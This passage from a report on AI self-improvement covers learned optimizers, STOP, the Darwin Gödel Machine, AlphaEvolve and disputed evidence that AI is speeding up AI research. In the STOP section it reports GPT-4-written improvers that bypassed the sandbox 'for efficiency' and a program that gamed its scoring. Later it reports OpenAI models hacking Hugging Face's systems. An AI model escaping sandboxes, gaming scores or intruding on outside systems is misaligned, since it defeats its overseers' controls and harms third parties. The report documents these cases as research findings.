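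The ranking also depends on the amount of training data. Muon did best with a standard amount for the size of the model, but two other matrix methods, Soap and Kron, did better with eight times as much. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found that two methods closer to Adam beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, because the other team's most carefully tuned experiments used much smaller batches, where averaging out noise matters more.

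A 1.1x speed-up is worth having when a training run costs many millions of dollars, but it is a one-time gain. Even if researchers used it to search for the next optimizer, they could test only about 10 percent more candidates for the same money.

### Learned optimizers since VeLO

More recent work has tried to make learned optimizers easier to use and reduce the compute they need. Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues introduced Celo in 2025 (*Celo: Training Versatile Learned Optimizers on a Compute Diet*). They changed the optimizer's design and how it was meta-trained, which reduced meta-training to 24 hours on a single GPU, compared with VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months. They report that Celo beat tuned hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of tasks unlike those used in its meta-training. As in architecture search, the reduction in compute came from people redesigning the method, not from using earlier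 learned optimizers to build better ones.

VeLO's code was for JAX, a Google programming library, while most researchers use PyTorch. Paul Janson and colleagues made learned optimizers available in PyTorch with their software, PyLO (*PyLO: Towards Accessible Learned Optimizers in PyTorch*, 2025). PyLO also speeds up the calculations. In one image-training test, it increased the training speed with a small learned optimizer from 39 images per second to 206.

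Janson and colleagues found that learned optimizers improved substantially when the user added a learning-rate schedule and weight decay, the slight shrinking of weights that AdamW uses. VeLO was supposed to make these and other manual choices unnecessary. No leading developer appears to have publicly reported training a flagship language model with a learned optimizer.

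## What changes when a language model proposes the improvements?

The search that found Lion changed its programs at random, one line at a time, and almost every change made them worse. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write the changes instead. Given a whole program and the scores of earlier versions, a language model can propose the kind of edit a programmer might try.

Searches in which a language model proposes the improvements need far fewer attempts and can work on almost any code. In one of them, letting the improver rewrite itself led to larger gains in a controlled comparison. But no published run shows the gains growing from one round to the next, and most of these systems never change the language model, which is responsible for most of their performance.

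### How the loop works

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes such a system as having two main parts, a language model that generates programs and an evaluator that scores them. The user typically provides the evaluator. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the loop in detail for the system of that name, which they built at Google DeepMind.

A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function. The system then draws a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The language model returns edits, each giving a piece of existing code and its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs the new program, and stores it with its score. Programs that score well become the starting points for later rounds.

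Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a small image classifier that has three ResNet blocks and trains with Adam. The language model's reply expands the network to six blocks and replaces Adam with AdamW, on the grounds that AdamW generally works better. AutoML-Zero could have found such a change only through a long series of lucky mutations. The language model presumably learned it from its training data, which contains much of the published research on the subject.

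The search space is also much larger. NASNet's controller chose from 13 operations and the Lion search from 45 functions, but a language model can write anything the programming language can express. FunSearch, DeepMind's 2023 forerunner of AlphaEvolve, changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts, while AlphaEvolve changes whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs thousands of attempts.

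Language models can often make sensible changes to long programs without anyone first breaking the code into small pieces, as Lenat did for Eurisko. This solves much of the problem that he came to blame for AM's decline.

People still choose the goal, write the scoring function and set the rule for picking which programs to build on. The scoring has to be automatic, so Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments.

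### STOP

A language model often gives better results when another program, known as a scaffold, calls it several times, checks its answers and keeps the best one. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to improve a scaffold that was itself designed to improve code.

They wrote the first version, I₀, by hand. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since I₀ is itself a piece of code, it can also work on itself, provided there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues scored an improver I by the average quality of the solutions it produced:

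$$\hat u(I)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\big(I(u_i,s_i)\big)$$

Here sᵢ is the starting solution to task i and uᵢ is the function that scores solutions to it. In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code, and the result takes over as the next improver:

$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\;I_{t-1})$$

This is a closed loop, though GPT-4's weights stay the same throughout.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule selects some of the positions and labels each string by whether those positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. A few labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. The hand-written improver scored about 61 percent. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose during the first three rounds, though some rounds brought no improvement. One reason is that an improver can get better at the puzzle without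 getting better at rewriting itself.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five tasks it had not practised on.

| Task | Starting solution | With the original improver | With the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
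| Splitting a network in two (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

Eurisko's wiring rules did not help with number theory, so this is a wider transfer than Lenat achieved. But all five tasks are small programming problems with automatic scores.

With two weaker language models, the average score fell from round to round, more slowly with Mixtral, an open model, than with GPT-3.5. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved the score by at least 3 percent. In one typical failure, GPT-3.5 proposed replacing random bits of text in the code, which did little harm to a short solution but ruined the improver's longer code.

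The gain factor k therefore depended heavily on a part the loop could not change. Even with GPT-4, three rounds of noisy scores are too few to tell whether k was above or below 1. GPT-4 came up with some search methods that researchers published only after its training data ended in 2021, but Zelikman and colleagues didn't think the resulting scaffolds were better than the ones experts had built by hand.

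STOP also had a scoring failure like that of H59, the Eurisko heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and was scored at over 1,000 percent accuracy. In a separate test, 0.42 percent of 10,000 improvers written by GPT-4 contained code that would have bypassed the sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted programs. The reason given in the accompanying comments was typically efficiency.

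### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed a much stricter self-improving program in *Gödel Machines* in 2003. It could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite was useful. It would start with axioms describing its hardware, code and goal, and search systematically for proofs based on them.

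The program would also have to prove that making the change now was better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber showed that every accepted rewrite would therefore be the best available overall, not just a small improvement that blocked a larger one. In principle, requiring a proof would also rule out the bugs that Eurisko kept introducing into its own code.

In practice, nobody can prove that most useful changes to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests might help one coding agent and hinder another, depending on which language model each agent uses. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced proof with testing. This gave up Schmidhuber's guarantee, since a change that does well on a sample of tasks may do harm elsewhere or lead to a dead end.

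Their system improves a coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that lets it read, write and run code. The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, but it could edit a file only by replacing its entire contents. Agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify their own code. The weights of the language models never changed.

In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive to be a parent. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, goes through the records of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the system tests it on more tasks. An agent's chance of being a parent is proportional to

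$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents already descended directly from it. With no such offspring, an agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.05. Weak agents therefore still get an occasional turn. This proved useful, because the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents.

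Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for these. Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages, for which the agents used o3-mini, an OpenAI model. The researchers also tried versions with one part of the method removed or changed.

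| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row separates the effect of self-modification from the effect of search. The score on SWE-bench rose by 30 points when each agent modified itself. It rose by 19 points when the original agent made all the changes, but progress soon slowed. More than a third of the 30-point gain therefore came from self-modification. None of the earlier programs, including the learned optimizers that trained one another, had a test this direct.

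The result comes from few runs, because one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues report repeating the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference there, but the comparison on SWE-bench is less certain.

The changes were sensible and fairly ordinary. The system learned to edit part of a file at a time, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a language model choose the best one. Some changes carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the agent evolved on Polyglot, it solved only about 1 percentage point more of the tasks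 than the starting agent.

The best agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent, but not the best commercial ones. Scores kept improving over the 80 rounds, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the improvement accelerated, and they leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains. The starting agent was very basic, which left room for a lot of easy progress, as with the randomly initialized optimizers.

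Just over half of the new agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced could still edit code. That is much better than Eurisko's record with changes to its control loop, which always caused bugs. But the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own outer loop, because the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed.

Later systems have tried to remove some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants, which is closer to what a self-improvement program needs than the agent's own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

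### AlphaEvolve

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved the code around a language model. AlphaEvolve has also made the model itself cheaper to train. Its gains are small percentages, but they apply to some of the largest computing systems in the world.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the post that announced the system, lists several:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google had already used it for more than a year.
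- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one kernel, a small program that runs on AI chips, 23 percent faster. This cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1 percent.
- Changes to FlashAttention, a kernel for the Transformer's attention mechanism, made it up to 32.5 percent faster.
- AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google removed them from the design of an upcoming AI chip.

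In the second item, the 23 percent kernel speedup cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent because the kernel accounts for about a twentieth of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5 percent.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a weak feedback loop. If Google used the whole 1 percent saving for more searching, and extra searching brought proportional gains, the next gain would be a hundredth of the first. That makes k about 0.01, compared with 0.2 for the self-optimizing compiler described earlier. Better versions of Gemini could matter much more, since Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with stronger language models. But most of each new Gemini's improvement comes from Google's researchers, data and chips rather than from a slightly faster kernel.

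AlphaEvolve has also improved other search programs, which the searches for architectures almost never did. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, its language model rewrote large parts of an optimization program, including the loss function and the optimizer. The rewritten program then found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires.

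It is hard to say whether AlphaEvolve's gains have grown. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up a year later, describes many more uses. The company's chip designers now use the system regularly, and in two days it found better rules for managing cached data, a task that had taken people months. It also cut unnecessary data writes in Spanner, Google's database, by 20 percent. But the follow-up gives no new figure for Gemini's training time or the total computing saved. A Google Cloud announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), updated in July 2026, still cites 0.7 percent for the computing saved.

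Some outside companies report much bigger gains. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. Google's engineers had probably already made the easy improvements to Gemini, while Klarna's model may have had more of them left to make.

Setting up a search can also take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes people working for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions, though Google DeepMind writes that it prepared most of its mathematical experiments in hours. AlphaEvolve's users mostly work on defining what counts as success, whereas Lenat spent his mornings deleting Eurisko's bad heuristics.

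### What the laboratories report

AlphaEvolve handles only tasks in which a program can score every attempt. AI developers now use language models much more widely, to write code, run experiments and analyze results. Most of the figures on this wider use come from the companies themselves.

In "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), Anthropic writes that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. The company says Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Tom's Hardware reports this figure in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* and asks whether the accompanying warnings are partly marketing. The figure does not show who decided what code to write or whether that code improved the next model.

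In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates research and development tasks on a scale created by Epoch AI, a research institute. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

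Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were at work on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time.

These numbers describe a remarkable change for half a year, but they are Anthropic's own. *AI's role in building AI surging* (Mint, 2026) reports that the company derived them from internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company thinks other laboratories could produce the same measure, with outside experts checking it. Until someone does, there is no way to know whether Anthropic's 26 percent is comparable to the same figure elsewhere.

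Even an accurate share would not measure how much research has sped up. If the tasks Claude leads had taken 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be smaller, because people still supervise these tasks and experiments still need computers, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

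Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the rate of progress due to AI. This finding is also a self-assessment, and it does not rule out a lasting speed-up of 50 percent, which would be very important.

OpenAI is also trying to automate its research. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that the company shared updates on this work in a post in early September. In the same post, OpenAI noted that it had paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup.

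In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still cited the September figures. It also reported technology investor Ben Horowitz's view that four conditions for models to build improved successors remained unmet.

### Do these systems belong with Eurisko and NAS?

STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve all meet this report's definition of a self-improvement program, and they have a lot in common with the older ones. People chose the goals and the scoring, the programs sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring, and the gains were useful but limited. Some of the largest improvements also came from outside the self-improvement loop. STOP made itself worse when it ran on GPT-3.5 and started to improve only after a switch to GPT-4. Similarly, Eurisko gained more from Lenat's redesign of its language than from any heuristic it found.

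But that dependence on the language model is also the best reason to treat the newer systems separately. A better language model improves every program that uses it to propose changes, and it can also help researchers build the next model, whereas a better image classifier did nothing to improve the NAS program that found it. The newer systems can also work on nearly any code, including their own, so narrow search spaces don't limit them the way they limited NAS.

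Their record is also very short. The main STOP results cover a few rounds, and the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80. A full round of AlphaEvolve's loop includes training a new version of Gemini, so there has been time for only a few. Eurisko's record is more informative about long runs, because Lenat worked on the program for years and saw it stop producing good ideas in mathematics.

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine can therefore reasonably be grouped with Eurisko, as programs that improved part of their own improvement process but relied on a component they could not improve. A laboratory that uses each model to help build the next differs because the language model itself also improves. It is too early to say that this approach has levelled off as NAS did, since Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research as recently as February 2026.

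## Did any of these programs change the overall rate of AI progress?

Eurisko, the architecture searches and the learned optimizers did not visibly change the rate of AI progress. Progress on broad measures did speed up in 2024, but AI was doing too little research then to have caused it. The best evidence that AI has since raised the rate concerns one company, Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of it.

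A visible break in AI progress would be a lasting rise in the growth rate of a broad measure, starting when the program's results came into use. On a logarithmic chart, steady growth is a straight line. A break makes that line steeper for years, while a one-time gain shifts it up without changing its slope. The measure has to be broad because a program can look revolutionary on the one task its designers chose, as Eurisko did at the game Traveller. The timing matters because growth rates also change for other reasons.

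### Image recognition

NAS had its greatest success in image recognition, so a change in the rate of progress should be easiest to find there. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI tracked how much computing it took to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the hand-designed network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and persuaded most of the field to switch to neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the photographs.

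Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from existing open-source code, and noted when each one reached that score. The compute needed is roughly

$$C = 3\times F\times N\times E$$

where F is the number of operations to classify one image, N is the number of training images (1.28 million) and E is the number of passes through them. The 3 is there because calculating the gradients takes about twice as much work as making the prediction. AlexNet needed 0.77 billion operations per image and 90 passes. EfficientNet-B0, the small network that Google found with NAS, needed 0.39 billion operations and 4 passes, which comes to 44 times less compute. Over the seven years, efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

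| Network | Published | Designed by | Efficiency relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | hand | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | hand | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | hand | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | hand | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | mid-2018 | hand | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | May 2019 | search | 44 |

EfficientNet is close to the trend set by hand-designed networks. If efficiency had kept growing at its average rate from AlexNet to ShuffleNet v2, it would have reached about 40 times AlexNet's level by May 2019. EfficientNet reached 44 times, which puts it roughly two months ahead of the trend. If the average rate is instead measured from AlexNet to ShuffleNet v1, the projection is about 65 times, and EfficientNet is behind the trend.

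EfficientNet is also the last point on the chart, so Hernandez and Brown's data can't show whether progress sped up after it. Hand-designed networks caught up within about two years, so it seems unlikely that search started a steeper trend. Their measure leaves out the compute used to find the network and counts only the compute used to train the finished one, which makes search look more efficient than it was.

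They also found that in translation, the Transformer matched Seq2Seq, a design from three years earlier, with 61 times less training compute. That is a bigger gain than image recognition made in seven years, and people designed the Transformer by hand.

### Language models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. They fitted this trend to results from more than 200 models.

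In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace such gains to particular inventions. They could account for about 6,900-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement over the period, and most of that came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, so small experiments tend to miss it. Among the improvements they tested or found in the literature, those whose benefit didn't depend on scale came to less than a factor of 100 in total. Swish, probably the most widely used product of an automated search, would account for at most a small part of that.

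Efficiency estimates of this kind are of little use for the newest models, because companies no longer publish how much compute they use. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by using only test scores. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models that were given different tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

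That is an acceleration of about 90 percent. Epoch AI also notes a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024 in a different measure, the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model can complete with a given success rate, usually 50 percent.

Epoch AI fitted several curves to the data and compared how well each predicted held-out results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, and two separate straight lines fitted those three best. They fitted better than a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper, as one would expect if progress were feeding back on itself. The data look like a change from one steady rate to another.

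### What caused the change in 2024?

Epoch AI associates the change with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The strongest support for this is that non-reasoning models have improved more slowly. Epoch reports that since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best overall score has risen by 14 points a year, but the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by only 6. If AI had been speeding up research in general, progress in non-reasoning models would probably have sped up too, although developers may have stopped working on them.

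The estimated break comes five months before the first reasoning models. But Epoch AI's method estimates a single date at which the trend changes, and Epoch acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. The index is also much less certain for models before 2023, which makes the earlier rate harder to estimate.

There was far too little AI-led research in April 2024 to have caused a 90 percent acceleration. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3, released that March, could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Claude was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025, and Google DeepMind did not announce AlphaEvolve until that May. The models that raised the index in 2024 came out of research done months earlier, using even weaker AI assistants.

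A reasoning model learns from its own attempts, but this isn't self-improvement, because people invented the training method and the model doesn't change how it learns. The chess program that this report excluded at the start didn't change how it learned either.

Part of the acceleration may come from how the ECI is scaled. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The distance between two ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, so a steeper line doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying ability grew faster.

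A total can also speed up when none of its parts do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's revenue, which has been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's, which has been growing tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, combined growth moves towards tenfold, even if neither company grows any faster. Something similar may have happened in 2024, when a quickly improving kind of model overtook a slowly improving one for the best score.

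### Has the rate risen as AI has taken on more research?

AI has taken on far more of the work since 2024. If that were starting a feedback loop, the rate of progress should have kept rising. In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* made the best-known case that no such loop is under way. He noted that even Anthropic's figures showed no research and development task that Claude had completed autonomously.

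Naam also used OpenAI's records of how often its models finished research tasks without help. The models succeeded on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time stayed at about 15 minutes for the first seven months of the year. By comparison, METR measured that length at three hours on coding tasks for one leading model, Mythos Preview.

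Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, Noahpinion, later summed up its argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writing that there is "no sign yet of an acceleration in the rate of AI progress." Epoch's index supports this for publicly tested models, because it has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

A straight line is evidence against a feedback loop strong enough to keep raising the rate of progress. But AI may still have contributed. Research may have been getting harder, in which case progress would have slowed without AI's help.

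The main evidence that progress did speed up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

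Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The earlier period falls almost entirely after Epoch's 2024 break, so this would be a further acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Taken literally, that guess means Anthropic now moves at about 2 times its old pace and would move at about 1.2 times without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

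Most of this acceleration is invisible from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, takes METR's findings as a sign of very rapid progress ahead, but concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. Naam wrote before METR published the evidence from internal models, so he could not take it into account.

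The case for METR's conclusion has serious gaps. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's own caveats, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this very little weight. Even writing code 12 times as fast wouldn't necessarily make experiments finish sooner.

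Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish largely agreed with the report. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that the exact size of the effect was hard to determine, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

How much the finding matters also depends on the threshold. Anthropic's safety policy describes progress as dramatically accelerated if it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July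 (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Naam maintained his view in a November 21 follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argued that the tasks AI can manage in real research at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than benchmarks and forecasts suggest. He used little or no data from Anthropic because, he wrote, the company had not released comparably detailed data.

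OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days earlier, estimated that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. This is compatible with a short 80 percent horizon, because both rates are still far below 80 percent. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them.

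Naam's data show how rarely AI can do research alone, while METR was told that Anthropic's speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people. Assistants that need frequent correction could still double a company's pace. Naam's data are therefore strong evidence against claims that AI can already run the whole research process, but only weak evidence against METR's estimate.

AI has probably raised the rate of progress at Anthropic, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. This is not yet evidence of a feedback regime, because METR's 1.9 compares the average rates in two periods, and a single step up would produce the same number as a rate that was still climbing. Once Anthropic releases the models, Epoch's public index should help show which of these happened.

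### How small a change could anyone have seen?

A doubling is large enough to show up in data like these, but a self-improvement program could be valuable and have a much smaller effect. Suppose that efficiency triples every year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, and that a program raises the logarithmic growth rate by a tenth. After two years, efficiency has grown by

$$3^{2\times 1.1}=3^{2.2}\approx 11.2$$

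instead of 3² = 9. The difference is about 25 percent, and the doubling time has fallen from 7.6 months to 6.9.

Ho and colleagues' interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a two-year gain of 3.3-fold to 28-fold, a range that includes both 9 and 11.2. Estimates for image recognition are no more certain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that compute requirements halved every 9 months, with an interval from 4 to 25. Their central estimate is also far from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

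This comparison is a little unfair because some errors affect the earlier and later periods equally and cancel out when measuring only the change. METR's estimate is a better guide because it compares two rates directly. If its result had been 1.1 instead of 1.9, with the same proportional uncertainty, the interval would have run from about 0.9 to 1.6, which is consistent with no acceleration.

The ECI has the same problem. A 10 percent speedup from 14 points a year would add 1.4 points after one year and 2.8 after two. Both are less than the width of Epoch's 90 percent interval for a single model, OpenAI's o3, which spans more than 3 points. Measurement may also get worse as models outgrow the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

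Adding up what the programs contributed is more informative when the effects are small. If efficiency triples every year, a 1 percent saving equals about three days of progress, and a 10 percent saving about a month. A program would have to add an extra 12 percent to efficiency every year to raise the growth rate by a tenth. AlphaEvolve's published saving on Gemini's training was 1 percent. No one has reported that learned optimizers contributed anything to the leading language models.

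The published uses of architecture search and learned optimizers give good evidence that neither changed the overall rate of AI progress. EfficientNet fell on the existing trend, and the gains that reached leading language models were too small or too infrequent to change the rate. Eurisko probably did not change it either, since hardly anyone outside Lenat's own projects used its results.

A rise of around 10 percent in the rate of AI progress would not produce a visible break in the trend, whatever caused it. In Eurisko's day, no broad measure could have shown even a doubling. Today, Google or another developer could be getting a steady 10 percent gain from automated search without publishing it, and the public trend would look the same.

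## Why did the gains not compound?

Most self-improvement programs had a gain factor close to zero because nothing they found went back into the improver. In the few that did feed their results back, the gain factor was higher for a while, but the loop depended on parts it could not change, and good candidates became harder to find. The programs also did only a small part of AI research, so even a perfect one could not have sped up the whole field by much.

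### Six explanations

There are six likely explanations, and each is a claim about k. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a convenient way to compare them. He breaks a number much like k into three parts:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\chi\,a}{\sigma}$$

Gains grow when R = χa/σ is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Here a is the percentage by which an improvement would raise the productivity of later research if all of it survived testing, training and deployment, χ is the fraction that does survive, and σ is the percentage by which the improvement makes the next advance harder. For example, if an improvement could make research 6 percent more productive, half of that survives, and the next advance becomes 4 percent harder, then R is 0.5 × 6 / 4, or 0.75, and the gains fade.

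| Explanation | What it would do to k | Programs that fit | Programs that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result did not improve the improver | k is about 0 from the start | NASNet, EfficientNet, Lion | Eurisko, self-training optimizers, STOP, Darwin Gödel Machine |
| People had fixed the search space | k falls to 0 as the space runs out | DARTS, Auto-sklearn | AutoML-Zero, AlphaEvolve |
| Testing candidates cost too much | k falls if the budget cuts the search short | Zoph and Le's search, VeLO | ENAS, DARTS |
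| Good candidates became rarer | k starts higher and falls | AM, Eurisko in mathematics | Darwin Gödel Machine, at least for 80 rounds |
| Results did not transfer to larger systems | Each round loses part of its gain | VeLO, Lion | NASNet |
| People still did the selecting | Rounds take longer, and k may even rise | Eurisko | NAS, self-training optimizers |

The best-supported explanation is that the results did not improve the system that produced them, so gains in one round did not lead to larger gains in the next. Haase had made a similar point about AM, and it also applies to NASNet and Lion. The most direct test comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gained more when each agent modified itself than when the original agent made every change. But the Darwin Gödel Machine and STOP could each improve only part of the system, because neither could change the language model that produced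 its proposals.

Architecture search levelled off so early because its search space was fixed. Random choice within that space does nearly as well as a search, so there is little left to find. But a fixed space can't be the whole explanation, because neither AutoML-Zero, which could build almost any learning program, nor AlphaEvolve, which can write almost any code, has shown compounding gains.

Architecture search also provides a natural experiment, because the compute needed for testing fell by a factor of several thousand over about two years. Accuracy hardly changed. If the compute needed for testing had been keeping k low, this reduction should have brought much larger gains. The result fits Burtsev's model, in which faster research produces gains sooner but also exhausts easy discoveries sooner, leaving R unchanged.

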